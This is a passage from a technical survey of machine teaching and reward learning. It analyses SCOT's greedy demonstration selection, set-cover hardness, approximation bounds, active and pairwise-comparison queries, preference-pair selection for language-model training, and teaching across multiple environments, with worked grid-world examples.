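SCOT's last step is greedy, so it may choose more demonstrations than necessary. With two features and a consistent set that has an interior, the minimum is easy to find. At most two half-spaces define that set, so the teacher only has to check whether one demonstration supplies both.

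The problem is NP-hard even with three features, so an algorithm that solved every case efficiently would also solve many other problems that have no known efficient method. Bharti and colleagues prove this for their behaviour-cloning learner by translating any set cover problem into a teaching problem. They turn each element into one corner of the polygon at height 10 described earlier, so every element needs its own half-space. They turn each subset into a state whose rejected actions produce exactly the difference vectors for that subset's elements. Demonstrating a state then covers the elements in its subset, so the fewest states that teach the policy correspond to the fewest subsets that cover all the elements.

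Their learner doesn't plan, so its weights describe a policy, whereas the weights of a learner that infers rewards describe a goal. The learned policy need not be optimal for any natural reward, and the weights don't show how to act if the transitions change. The hardness result still applies to learners that infer rewards, because both kinds of learner must satisfy the same inequalities when γ = 0.

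The diamond game is an easy case of a hard problem. The teacher needs only two of the 15,624 boards, one for each extreme ray. A single board can't supply both rays, because the player must pick slot 1 for one ray and a slot with another to its left for the other.

The polygon tower from the same experiments is also easy for a greedy teacher. State s supplies the directions of a regular polygon with s corners, so a state is unnecessary whenever the tower contains a larger multiple of it. With states 2 to 44, the teacher needs only the 22 states from 23 to 44. Greedy search found the minimum in all 12 towers that Bharti and colleagues tried, but it could hardly have failed, because a state always supplies fewer missing directions than any larger multiple not yet shown, and none once such a multiple has been shown.

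### How far greedy search can miss

Brown and Niekum claim that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations. That constant applies to a different problem, in which the teacher can give only n demonstrations and wants to cover as many half-spaces as possible. Greedy search then covers at least 63% as many as the best n demonstrations could. SCOT has no such limit and adds demonstrations until they cover every half-space.

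SCOT can need more than 1/(1 − 1/e) ≈ 1.58 times the minimum number of demonstrations, so the claim would be false if it meant that this ratio is an upper limit. Suppose a policy needs 30 half-spaces. Demonstrations A and B supply 15 each, with no overlap. Four other demonstrations supply 16, 8, 4 and 2, also with no overlap among them, and each shares half of its half-spaces with A and half with B.

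Greedy search first picks the demonstration that supplies 16 half-spaces. A and B would then each add only 7, so it picks the demonstration that supplies 8. A and B would then each add 3, so it picks the one that supplies 4, and finally the one that supplies 2. It uses four demonstrations, twice the minimum of two. The first two cover 24 of the 30 half-spaces, or 80%, so the budget guarantee holds. Extending the pattern with demonstrations that supply 32, 64 and so on makes the ratio of greedy's count to the minimum as large as we like, and the polygon construction turns each such pattern into a teaching problem.

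The correct guarantee grows with the logarithm of d, the largest number of needed half-spaces that one demonstration supplies:

greedy number ≤ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d) × minimum number ≤ (1 + ln d) × minimum number.

Wolsey proved a general version in 1982, in a paper that Brown and Niekum cite. For set cover, the bound can be proved by giving each half-space a weight. When greedy search chooses a demonstration that supplies c missing half-spaces, each of them gets a weight of 1/c, so the weights add up to the number of demonstrations chosen. While j half-spaces from a demonstration in the best solution are still missing, greedy search could choose that demonstration and gain all j. The demonstration it does choose therefore supplies at least j missing half-spaces, so the next of the original j to be covered gets a weight of at most 1/j. The weights of the half-spaces from one demonstration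 in the best solution thus add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d. Summing over all the demonstrations in the best solution gives the bound.

A single state-action pair supplies at most |A| − 1 half-spaces, one for each rejected action. Bharti and colleagues therefore bound the ratio of the number of pairs greedy search uses to the minimum by log(|A| − 1), but the bound should be 1 + log(|A| − 1). With three actions their formula gives 0.69, which would mean that greedy search uses fewer pairs than the minimum. With four actions, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 gives a ratio of 1.83. If the 9 × 9 grids have four actions, as the six-cell grid does, greedy search's average of 17.16 pairs implies that the smallest set covering the same half-spaces averages at least 17.16/1.83 ≈ 9.4 pairs, which is more than the volume method ever used.

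A trajectory can supply many more half-spaces than a single pair, so the guarantee is weaker for long demonstrations. The budget version may be more useful to a teacher with little time, but it treats all half-spaces as equally important. In the grid, covering only −w₀ ≥ 0 covers half the list, but the learner could still conclude that the grey cell is the best place to be.

### Choices the learner has not seen

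SCOT's own list of half-spaces rests on an assumption about what the learner knows. When the teacher demonstrates action a in state s, SCOT counts the half-space

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

as taught for every alternative b. The vector μ(s, a) includes everything the teacher does after a. A learner who has seen only the pair (s, a) doesn't know what the teacher does next. It can conclude only that a is optimal, or

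best value after a ≥ best value after b,

where "best" depends on the weights the learner is considering. Brown and Niekum treat the two inequalities as equivalent. They are equivalent when the teacher's policy is optimal for those weights, but that is what the learner is trying to find out.

A small example shows the difference. Action a leads to a state where the agent chooses between feature 1 and feature 2, and action b leads to feature 3. The teacher prefers feature 1, so she takes a and then feature 1. SCOT credits the first move with w₁ ≥ w₃. A learner who has seen only that move knows that

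max(w₁, w₂) ≥ w₃,

since the agent may have taken a to reach feature 2. This region is the union of the half-spaces w₁ ≥ w₃ and w₂ ≥ w₃, and it isn't convex. The weights (3, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 2) both satisfy the inequality, but their average, (1.5, 1.5, 2), doesn't. Once the learner also sees the teacher choose feature 1, it knows that w₁ ≥ w₂. The maximum is then w₁, so the inequality becomes w₁ ≥ w₃ and the region is convex again.

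A union arises only from uncertainty about what follows a. When the continuation after b is unknown, a has to be at least as good as the best possible one, and therefore at least as good as each of them, which gives an intersection of half-spaces.

SCOT still teaches correctly in this example, because its list also includes w₁ ≥ w₂, which it can cover only by demonstrating the later choice. But SCOT fails on the grid if each demonstration is a single state-action pair. It chooses only the move down from the top-right cell, and takes this move to imply −w₀ ≥ 0 because bumping into the wall first would only have delayed the exit. But the learner hasn't seen the agent exit. The weights (1, −1) also make moving down optimal, as the start of an endless walk among the white cells. A learner who plans with these weights loses 5.90 if the true weights are (−1, −3).

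The single move is optimal for every w in a wedge of about 156 degrees, while the consistent set spans only 21 degrees. Adding the move up from the bottom-left cell into the exit narrows the wedge to exactly the consistent set, because that move is optimal only when both weights are zero or negative. No single pair can do this, because only the move from the top-right cell excludes (−1, −2). The smallest teaching set therefore has two pairs, while SCOT's has one.

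SCOT can also miss constraints that a demonstration implies. From the move up from the bottom-left cell, it derives only w₀ ≤ 0, because its inequalities compare the exit with one wrong move followed by the teacher's policy. The learner sees that the episode has ended, so it can compare that outcome with every other route and conclude that w₁ ≤ 0 as well.

In a deterministic environment, a teacher can avoid crediting a trajectory with too many half-spaces by demonstrating it to its end. The learner then knows the exact feature counts after a, and can infer at least every half-space that SCOT credits. If transitions are random, the teacher has to demonstrate her action in every state that could follow, since one trajectory shows only one outcome. A trajectory that stops after a fixed number of steps also fails to show her actions in the states that would follow.

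The 9 × 9 test used single pairs, so the problem could have arisen there, but the loss of 0.001 suggests that it had little effect. About 17 pairs spread over 81 cells may have revealed enough about the later choices. The risk is greater in a task with an exit and only a few demonstrations.

Melo and Lopes (2021), in *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, object that both teaching algorithms need a learner who knows the teacher's policy or can sample from it, which they consider often unrealistic. Their learner works with an unknown value v(s) for each state instead. A demonstration of a in s requires the expected v of the next state to be higher after a than after any other action. This condition is linear in v and doesn't involve the teacher's later choices. The learner then recovers the reward as

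r(s) = v(s) − γ × (the highest expected v(s′) over all actions).

Because this formula takes a maximum, a convex set of values can correspond to a non-convex set of rewards. The method does not require knowing the policy, but a learner that knows only part of it still has a set of rewards that is hard to work with.

The teacher also has to know how the learner models the environment, including the discount factor it assumes. Melo and Lopes study a teacher with several learners whose models differ. They show that one set of demonstrations generally can't teach the true reward to two learners who would act differently under it. They propose showing all the learners the state-action pairs that their individual teaching sets share, then showing each learner the rest of its own set separately. With L learners and J shared pairs, this saves J(L − 1) demonstrations compared with teaching each learner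 alone.

### Learners that expect a good teacher

A learner can infer more from a demonstration if it knows that a teacher chose the demonstration to be informative. Suppose the learner sees a single path from the bottom-right cell of the grid to the exit. Taken as ordinary behaviour, the path fits any weights with w₁ ≤ w₀ ≤ 0. But a good teacher who wanted to show that grey is at least 2.539 times as bad as white would have started in the top-right cell. So the choice of the bottom-right cell is some evidence that grey is only moderately bad and that the agent would take the shortcut.

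Brown and Niekum build this reasoning into Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL, or BIO-IRL. They multiply the usual likelihood of the demonstrations by

e^(−λ × information gap).

To compute the gap for a candidate reward, the learner runs SCOT as if that reward were the true one and keeps as many demonstrations as the teacher gave. It then uses the angles between normals to score how closely those from each set of demonstrations, SCOT's and the teacher's, match those of the candidate's consistent set. The gap is the absolute difference between the two scores. A large λ means the learner is confident that the teacher chose well, and λ = 0 gives ordinary Bayesian inference.

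In a simulated task of sorting balls into four bins, BIO-IRL learned more from each demonstration than the ordinary method did, averaged over 50 random rewards. SCOT chose the demonstrations, so the teacher behaved exactly as the learner assumed. Human teachers may not, since only 5 of the 40 people whom Cakmak and Lopes left without guidance chose optimally. If a teacher picks starting points carelessly, a learner who reads meaning into them could end up further from the truth than one who treats the path as ordinary behaviour. Brown and Niekum leave it to future work to estimate how informative a demonstrator is.

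### Learners that have to ask

Without a teacher to choose the examples, a learner can name a state and ask what the expert would do there. This is active learning, and it usually takes more demonstrations than teaching because the learner has to choose each question before it knows the answer. In the grid, a good first question is which path the expert would take from the top-right cell. If the expert takes the detour, the learner needs no more demonstrations. If the expert takes the shortcut, the learner still doesn't know whether the expert would also cut through the grey cell from the bottom-middle one, so it has to ask again.

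Brown and Niekum use SCOT as a benchmark for such learners. On 100 random 10 × 10 grids with ten features, each question produced an optimal trajectory of 20 steps from the chosen state. They compared random questions with three ways of choosing:

- the state where the learner is least sure of the action;
- the trajectory expected to change the learner's beliefs most;
- the state with the highest plausible policy loss, measured at the 95th percentile of the posterior.

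The three methods performed about equally well for the first few questions. Later, asking where the action was most uncertain did no better than asking at random, while the method based on policy loss performed close to SCOT.

SCOT's result is only an approximate lower bound on the number of questions, although Brown and Niekum describe it as a lower bound. A greedy teacher can use more demonstrations than necessary, so a lucky or clever learner could need fewer questions than SCOT's result. A true lower bound would require the exact minimum, which is hard to compute for the reasons above.

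Some active methods do come with a guarantee on the number of questions. Melo and Lopes, in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a finite list of candidate rewards, each of which predicts one optimal action in every state. Their learner usually asks about the state where the candidates, weighted by their current probability, disagree most. If they largely agree everywhere, it looks for two similar states for which they predict different actions and asks about one of them. After each answer it lowers the probability of the candidates that predicted something else. With N candidates, the probability that the learner's best guess is wrong after t questions is at most

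N(1 − λ)ᵗ,

where λ now depends on how reliable the answers are and how well the available questions separate the candidates. The number of questions therefore grows with the logarithm of N. Suppose there are 500 candidates and five actions, the expert never errs, and the learner allows a 5% chance for each wrong action. In the best case λ is about 0.23, and the bound guarantees 95% confidence after 35 questions. Nine questions that each eliminated half of the candidates would be enough to find the right one, so the guarantee is cautious.

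The bound also has conditions that fail easily. The learner must assume a higher error rate than the expert's actual one, but the two rates are equal in the experiments by Melo and Lopes. This makes λ zero, so the bound cannot explain the good results they report there. λ can also be zero when candidates allow several optimal actions in a state, in which case Melo and Lopes aim only to identify one optimal action in each state.

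The list of candidates must also be restricted enough that an answer in one state narrows the options in others. If every state-action pair can have its own reward, any of the 1,024 deterministic policies for the grid's five non-exit cells could be optimal. An answer about one cell then rules out nothing in the other four, so the learner has to ask about all five. With two colours as the only features, one path from the top-right cell fixes the action in every cell, including the grey one that the agent never enters.

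## What pairwise comparisons add, and how many are needed

An error-free comparison of two complete trajectories gives one half-space, as the detour and the shortcut showed earlier. If ξ⁺ is better than ξ⁻, and Φ(ξ) holds the discounted feature counts of a single trajectory, the true weights satisfy

w·(Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0.

The learner only has to add up the features along the two paths. It doesn't need to know the transitions or guess what the teacher would do next, so it avoids the non-convex regions that partial demonstrations can leave.

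*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also treats corrections and emergency stops as choices between trajectories. When someone corrects a robot's path, the corrected path is ξ⁺ and the original is ξ⁻. If the agent in the six-cell grid takes the shortcut and someone redirects it along the bottom row, the learner gets the constraint 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0, the same one it would get from comparing the two routes. When someone presses an emergency stop, ξ⁻ is the path the robot would have followed, and ξ⁺ is the path up to the stop, after which the robot stays where it is.

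The half-space from a stop depends on what we assume happens afterward. Suppose the agent in the top-right cell is about to enter the grey cell and bump against the wall forever, and someone stops it before it moves. If it then stays in that white cell forever, the difference vector is (10, 0) − (1, 9) = (9, −9), so w₀ ≥ w₁. If the stop ends the episode, the vector is (1, 0) − (1, 9) = (0, −9), so w₁ ≤ 0, which neither implies nor follows from w₀ ≥ w₁.

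### The fewest comparisons for a teacher who knows the weights

If the policy's consistent set has an interior, a teacher who wants her comparisons to leave exactly that set needs one comparison for each half-space that remains after removing the redundant ones.

Let K be the cone generated by the policy's difference vectors. A comparison whose vector lies outside K would remove part of the consistent set, so every comparison vector must lie in K. By the covering lemma, these vectors must include one on each extreme ray of K. A single vector can't lie on two extreme rays, so the minimum number of comparisons is the number of extreme rays.

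In the grid, K has two extreme rays, so she needs two comparisons:

- From the top-right cell, the detour is better than the shortcut, which gives 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 as before.
- From the bottom-left cell, going straight up to the exit is better than bumping into the wall once and then going up. The difference vector is (1.9 − 2.71, 0) = (−0.81, 0), which gives −w₀ ≥ 0.

A single demonstration, the walk from the top-right cell, gives both. The difference is much greater in the largest polygon tower that Bharti and colleagues tested. There, 22 demonstrated states were enough to teach the policy, but a teacher using comparisons would need 604, one for each remaining half-space.

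However, the minimum number of comparisons is much easier to find than the minimum number of demonstrations. Each comparison supplies one half-space, so the teacher only has to remove the redundant half-spaces and doesn't have to solve a set cover problem.

This count assumes that suitable pairs of trajectories exist. They always do if transitions are deterministic and the teacher can start a trajectory in any state. She gets the half-space for replacing π(s) with b by comparing two trajectories from s, one that follows π throughout and one that takes b first and then follows π.

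With random transitions, the counts after b are an average over several possible trajectories, so there may be no pair of single trajectories whose counts differ by the right vector. Suppose a safe action always leads to feature 3, while a gamble leads to feature 1 or feature 2 with equal probability. If the true weights are (0, 3, 2), the safe action is better by 0.5. A demonstration of the safe action shows that 2w₃ ≥ w₁ + w₂. Comparisons of single outcomes show only that w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ w₁, which the weights (0, 10, 2) also satisfy, even though they make the gamble better. More comparisons of single outcomes can't rule out those weights, so the person has to compare the two actions, with their probabilities.

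### Going past the consistent set

Demonstrations of optimal behaviour can't narrow the weights beyond the policy's consistent set. Comparisons can, because neither trajectory has to be optimal.

Suppose the true weights are (−1, −4). From the top-right cell, the shortcut through grey returns −5.41. The agent can lengthen the white detour by stepping back or bumping into a wall, so white routes can have any length of five cells or more, counting the start and the exit. Comparing the shortcut with each of these routes gives a different inequality.

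| Cells in white route | Its return | Better route | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4.095 | white | w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ |
| 6 | −4.686 | white | w₁ ≤ 3.195w₀ |
| 7 | −5.217 | white | w₁ ≤ 3.786w₀ |
| 8 | −5.695 | shortcut | w₁ ≥ 4.317w₀ |
| 9 | −6.126 | shortcut | w₁ ≥ 4.795w₀ |

Together, the comparisons with seven and eight cells imply the other three, as well as w₀ ≤ 0. They narrow the 21-degree consistent set to a wedge about 1.8 degrees wide. Demonstrations by an optimal agent in this grid can't narrow it this far, because the agent takes the five-cell route and never has to choose between worse routes.

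A teacher can use two comparisons either to describe the consistent set exactly or to narrow the learner to a wedge inside it that is less than a tenth as wide. With k features, k half-spaces can enclose a direction as tightly as we like. If the environment offers suitable trajectories, k comparisons can therefore place the learner inside the consistent set, which is enough for it to act well, even if describing that set exactly would take hundreds. The polygon tower has three features, so three comparisons might suffice there instead of 604.

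In the grid, comparisons can make the wedge as narrow as we like. An agent can move between the grey cell and the cell below it in any pattern, and these paths give thresholds arbitrarily close to 4 from either side. Unlimited comparisons would therefore recover the true weights up to scale.

Comparisons between trajectories with different starting states can also detect potential-based shaping. Shaping lowers a trajectory's return by the potential of its first state, so it doesn't affect comparisons from the same start. Suppose a learner is considering a reward with a potential of −5 in the bottom-right cell. Under that reward, the walk from there to the exit returns 1.561 instead of −3.439, which is more than the −2.71 returned by the walk from the bottom-middle cell. Under the true weights, the walk from the bottom-middle cell is better, so one comparison rules out this potential. Optimal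 behaviour can't provide this evidence, because the agent doesn't choose where it starts.

### When the extra precision is useful

The extra precision does not help a learner that plans exactly in the original environment, because any weights in the interior of the consistent set already give zero policy loss.

A pairwise comparison is useful when the learner has to choose between options that an optimal expert rejected. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) gives an example with three actions that lead to three different states. The expert always picks the best one. A reward of 1 for that state and 0 for the other two explains the expert's choice, but it treats the rejected states as equal when one is far worse than the other. If the expert's action later leads somewhere else, the learner may have to choose between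 the rejected states, and this reward gives it no reason to prefer either. Comparing those two states would show which is worse.

Suppose a change to the grid's bottom row lengthens the white route to 30 cells. A learner using the weights (−1, −300), which are in the original consistent set, would still take it. Under the true weights, its return would be −9.58, which is 4.17 lower than the shortcut's −5.41. A learner using any weights inside the 1.8-degree wedge would choose correctly between the shortcut and a white route of any length.

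Further precision brings smaller and smaller gains, because a learner whose estimated ratio is nearly right makes mistakes only where the two options are almost equally good. For example, a learner that used (−1, −3.7) would wrongly prefer the shortcut to a seven-cell white route, but it would lose only 0.19.

### Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops

Larian and colleagues measured how fast each kind of feedback shrinks the set of possible weights, using randomly drawn feedback on a small grid of white and grey cells. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest set, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

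The paper also varied the budget from 1 to 20 queries, with 100 random draws for each setting. A single demonstration left only a small region of possible reward functions, and further demonstrations hardly narrowed it. The region left by comparisons kept shrinking and was nearly as small at 15 or more queries. Measured by volume, demonstrations left the smaller region at every budget up to 20, even though the paper describes a crossover at which comparisons overtake them.

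Counting queries this way favours demonstrations, because the answer to a comparison carries one bit, while a path of four moves with four possible actions each can carry up to eight. Drawing the feedback at random also puts comparisons at a disadvantage. In the six-cell grid, the two comparisons with seven and eight cells leave 0.5% of all directions, while no number of demonstrations leaves less than 6%.

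Proposition 1 in the same paper states that, with unlimited feedback, the weights consistent with every true comparison are a strict subset of those consistent with every optimal demonstration. Larian and colleagues observe that each constraint from a demonstration compares an optimal trajectory with another from the same start, so it is already one of the comparisons. They show that the subset is strict by taking two suboptimal trajectories, such as the shortcut and the seven-cell route, whose order is fixed by comparisons but may be left open by demonstrations.

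The word "may" is needed because some environments have no such pair. If only two trajectories are possible, a comparison and a demonstration give the same half-space. The appendix, which the journal may not have peer-reviewed, therefore adds a genericity assumption that some true comparison is not implied by the demonstrations and cuts off a region of positive volume. This assumes outright that comparisons leave strictly fewer weights than demonstrations, so the proof itself shows only that they don't leave more.

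Even the inclusion holds only under certain conditions. It can fail when trajectories are equally good, because the proposition uses only comparisons in which one trajectory is strictly better. Suppose three outcomes have true weights (1, 1, 0), and the agent demonstrates both of the good ones. The learner then knows that w₁ = w₂. Strict comparisons show only that the first two outcomes are each better than the third, so they also allow (3, 1, 0), which the demonstrations rule out. Letting people answer "equally good" solves this problem. The inclusion also fails in the example of the safe action and the gamble, where transitions are random, although the environments in the paper's main experiments are deterministic.

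Brown and colleagues had already proved a weaker result that avoids these difficulties. Knowing a complete ranking of all policies, with ties allowed, leaves no more possible weights than knowing only the optimal policy. The result also holds when transitions are random, because their constraints use each policy's expected feature counts.

Larian and colleagues prove similar propositions for corrections and stops. Their corrections always compare trajectories from the same start, so unrestricted comparisons have an advantage over corrections only if there is more than one starting state. For stops, the printed formula requires stopping to be better than continuing at every point of every trajectory. The true weights can violate this. In the grid, for example, walking to the exit returns −4.10, which is better than the −10 from standing still forever. The formula should include only the stops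 that a person with the true weights would make.

### Random comparisons

A learner that doesn't know the weights can't pick out the two decisive comparisons in advance. It could ask about random pairs instead. Brown and colleagues estimate that, to eliminate x% of the wrong weights, it is enough to have

t = log₂(1/(1 − x/100))

random half-spaces. For 99%, this gives seven.

The formula's derivation assumes a finite list of candidate weights, of which only a negligible share is correct. Each half-space eliminates half of the full list. The derivation also assumes that the wrong candidates are spread evenly over the half-spaces, so each new half-space eliminates half of the remaining candidates.

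This last assumption fails for candidates close to the truth. With two features, a comparison eliminates a wrong direction only if its boundary line falls between that direction and the true one. If the boundary lines are uniformly random and the wrong direction is θ degrees from the true one, the probability of this is θ/180. The direction therefore survives t comparisons with probability (1 − θ/180)ᵗ. Averaging over all directions gives

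expected share left = 1/(t + 1).

With two features, seven random comparisons leave 12.5% of reward directions on average, and eliminating 99% takes 99 comparisons. With many features, most wrong directions are nearly perpendicular to the true one, so each of the first few comparisons eliminates about half of those left. But the share left after t comparisons with k features eventually falls in proportion to 1/tᵏ⁻¹, which is much slower than halving with each comparison.

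By the same formula, random comparisons should overtake demonstrations at t = 16, when 1/(t + 1) drops below 6%, the share of directions in the grid's consistent set. This is close to the range where the two curves in Larian and colleagues' experiment approach each other.

Real pairs of trajectories are rarely as informative as uniformly random half-spaces, which Brown and colleagues call infeasible to sample in practice. They instead generate ranked trajectories by adding increasing amounts of noise to an imitation of the demonstrator. Larian and colleagues found a related problem in grids with lava, where touching lava had by far the largest reward weight. Random pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so the learner learned less from comparisons than from emergency stops, which tended to come just before the agent entered the lava.

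### Choosing the next question

A question is worth asking only if both answers are still possible. The learner can check this by solving two linear programmes, one to find remaining weights with w·x > 0 and one to find remaining weights with w·x < 0. If no such weights exist in either case, the answer would give a redundant half-space.

Some useful questions eliminate more of the remaining volume than others. Suppose a share p of that volume is consistent with one answer and 1 − p with the other, and the true weights are equally likely to be anywhere in it. The expected share eliminated is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p), which is largest when the question splits the volume in half.

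In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues choose each question by the volume of possible weights it removes. They represent uncertainty about the weights by a log-concave distribution, a family that includes bell curves and uniform distributions on convex sets, and they bound the number of rounds needed to converge. In simulated driving, their method converged faster than methods that chose questions passively or didn't construct new trajectories for the questions. They also tried it with people.

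The grid shows how many questions this can save. The walk from the top-right cell shows that white steps have negative reward and that the five-cell route has a higher total reward than the shortcut. To find out how bad grey is, a learner can then compare the shortcut with white routes of 6 to 20 cells. If it asks about 13 cells, then 9, 7 and 8, it finds the 1.8-degree wedge in four questions. If it asks about the 15 lengths in random order, it needs about 11 questions on average to cover both 7 and 8.

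This learner starts with a demonstration and then makes comparisons. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) also combine the two in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. They describe learning from comparisons alone as very inefficient, because it uses binary answers to learn a continuous function with many dimensions. But Sadigh and colleagues point out that people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or the motion of a robot arm with many joints. People who can't perform such a motion may still be able to judge which of two is better.

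Choosing a good question also takes computing time. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) presents a method that saves time by selecting several questions at once, but later questions in a batch can't depend on earlier answers. In the grid, the learner could ask about 9, 13 and 17 cells together, and then about 6, 7 and 8 cells. It would need six questions instead of four, but only two rounds.

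Questions that split the volume evenly can be hard to answer. In the four-question search, the two routes in the first question differ by 2.05 in return, but those in the third differ by only 0.19. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) criticises methods that aim only to reduce the learner's uncertainty, because people give more wrong answers when the options are hard to tell apart. It proposes choosing questions by information gain, which also accounts for whether the person can answer confidently.

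### How the number of questions grows

The number of questions also depends on how many trajectories the learner has to rank. Jamieson and Nowak's *Active Ranking Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) studies n objects in a d-dimensional space, where a person prefers whichever object is closer to an unknown reference point. This geometry allows only about n²ᵈ rankings, far fewer than the n! possible without it. Their algorithm identifies a randomly selected ranking with slightly more than d log n comparisons on average. If the pairs to compare are chosen at random, the learner has to compare almost all of them.

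The expression d log n describes how the number of comparisons grows, not its exact value. Each comparison gives one bit, so telling apart n²ᵈ equally likely rankings takes about 2d log₂ n comparisons. For 1,000 objects in five dimensions, this is about 100. Standard sorting would take about 10,000, and comparing every pair would take 499,500.

Linear rewards fit into this setting because, if the reference point is very far away in the direction w, the closest trajectory is the one with the highest w·Φ(ξ). But the guarantee is for an average over all rankings by distance, and linear rewards produce only some of these, so the same average may not hold for linear rewards alone.

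*Average-case Complexity of Teaching Convex Polytopes via Halfspace Queries* (2020) studies the same ranking problem with a teacher who already knows the ranking. She needs one comparison for each side of the region of weights that produces it. For linear rewards with three features, the boundary plane of each possible comparison cuts the unit sphere in a great circle. If no three of N circles meet at a point, they divide the sphere into N(N − 1) + 2 regions, separated by 2N(N − 1) arcs. Each arc borders two regions, so a region has fewer than four sides on average. The average is even lower if three or more circles meet at a point.

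With three features, a teacher therefore needs fewer than four comparisons on average to teach a ranking, however many trajectories there are. The number a learner needs still grows with log n, because the learner must first find the region. Some rankings can take many more comparisons to teach than the average, since a region can have any number of sides.

### Which answers to compare when training a language model

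Developers of language models face a similar choice when they train a model on people's preferences. They generate several answers to each prompt and pay people to say which of two is better. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) note that answers are much cheaper to generate than to label. They propose generating many answers and labelling only the most informative pairs, chosen before any labels arrive.

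Their analysis uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains the model on labelled pairs without fitting a separate reward model. The objective is a high reward, minus a penalty β for moving away from the starting model π₀. The best policy gives answer y to prompt x with probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

In the grid, the agent behaves the same way under every reward inside the wedge. Here, any change in the reward difference between two answers to the same prompt changes the policy, so the policy stays the same only if the rewards of all answers to a prompt shift by the same constant. More precise knowledge of the reward therefore always improves the policy, at least slightly.

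The labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the better answer wins more often the larger its advantage. Han and colleagues prove that, with n labels, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

trace(I Σ⁻¹)/n.

When the model's scores are linear in known features, Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the labelled pairs, where x is a pair's difference vector multiplied by β. Σ measures how much information the labels provide about each direction, and the matrix I measures how strongly each direction affects the model's answers. There is also a proven lower bound of the same form, so another method of learning from the same choice of pairs could improve only the constant.

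Volume removal weights all directions equally, but this criterion gives more labels to directions that affect behaviour more. Suppose there are two separate directions, and the policy is 100 times as sensitive to one as to the other, so I has entries 100 and 1. If a share p of the labels goes to the sensitive direction, the trace is proportional to 100/p + 1/(1 − p). An equal split gives 202. The best split, p = 10/11, gives 121, so it reaches the same bound with 40% fewer labels.

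The best pairs to compare depend on the true weights, which training has yet to find. Han and colleagues use the starting model's weights instead, with a guarantee that depends on how far those are from the true ones. In simulations, this did almost as well as using the true weights and better than choosing pairs uniformly. Choosing answers in proportion to the starting model's probabilities did poorly, so the answers a model gives most often are not necessarily the most useful to compare.

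They also tested the method on two small language models, against a benchmark that used arbitrary pairs. With GPT-2-large and film reviews, they selected 175 comparisons from 1,000 prompts and got a better trade-off between reward and distance from the starting model than the benchmark did. With Pythia-2.8B, they selected 50% or 60% of 160,800 existing preference pairs, and GPT-4.1, acting as judge, favoured the resulting answers more often than the benchmark's. Neither test compared the method with other careful ways of selecting pairs.

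## Why one environment may not be enough

In the six-cell grid, comparing the shortcut with white routes of seven and eight cells narrowed the possible weights far more than the optimal policy did, because the comparisons included routes that an optimal agent would never take. An observer can get the same information from demonstrations if she can change the environment so that the agent has to choose between those routes.

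This works because the difference vectors depend on the transitions. A new wall or door changes where the actions lead, and if the agent responds with a different policy, the feature counts change too. Repainting a cell changes its features. Only the weights w stay the same, so a reward that explains the agent's behaviour in one environment can make bad behaviour optimal in another.

### Two layouts, one reward

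Suppose the true weights are (−1, −4) and γ = 0.9. The agent starts in a white room. It can reach the white exit through a single grey room, or go round through a corridor of white rooms. In layout A the white route has seven rooms, counting the start and the exit. In layout B it has eight. (These are rooms joined by doors because a square grid can't hold both layouts. On a square grid, all direct routes between the same two cells have an odd number of cells or all have an even number, and the shortcut has three.)

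The shortcut returns −5.41 in both layouts. The white route returns −5.22 in A and −5.70 in B, so the agent goes round in A and crosses the grey room in B. The two choices give

- layout A: 3.786w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0;
- layout B: w₁ − 4.317w₀ ≥ 0.

Adding these gives −0.531w₀ ≥ 0, so w₀ can't be positive. Dividing by w₀, which is negative unless both weights are zero, turns the two inequalities into

3.786 ≤ w₁/w₀ ≤ 4.317.

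The walk in A alone leaves a wedge of about 15 degrees, because it shows that grey is more than 3.786 times as bad as white but sets no upper limit. The walk in B alone leaves about 71 degrees, because it sets almost no lower limit on how bad grey is. Together they leave 1.8 degrees, the same wedge that the two comparisons gave.

A learner that has seen only the walk in B could settle on the weights (−1, −1). In a third layout, where the short route has three grey rooms in a row and the white route has seven rooms, these weights favour the grey route. The grey route's true return is −11.41, which is 6.20 lower than the white route's.

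Seeing the agent's full policy in B would prevent this mistake. If the agent starts one room along the corridor, it walks on to the exit instead of turning back towards the grey room, which shows that grey is at least 3.195 times as bad as white. The information a second environment adds therefore depends on how much of the policy the learner has seen in the first.

A demonstration in a harder environment can make one in an easier environment redundant. A learner that has seen the agent take a seven-room detour knows that it would also take a five-room one, but seeing the five-room detour doesn't show that it would take the longer one. Larian and colleagues show the same asymmetry in a pair of small grids, where every reward consistent with the optimal policy in one is also consistent with the optimal policy in the other. They then sampled 200 layouts of 2 × 3 cells, 40 for each number of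 grey cells from one to five. In some layouts the consistent rewards formed a thin wedge, while in others, typically those with more grey cells, they formed a much larger region.

### Directions that an environment cannot show

In some environments, even unlimited feedback of every kind leaves the reward ambiguous. Theorem 1 in the same paper gives a condition for this. Take two environments with the same features and the same true weights w⋆. Let V₁ be the span of the difference vectors between all pairs of trajectories possible in the first environment, that is, all vectors that can be built by adding and rescaling those differences. Define V₂ the same way for the second.

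If V₂ contains a direction that is not in V₁, some weight vector is consistent with all feedback from the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second.

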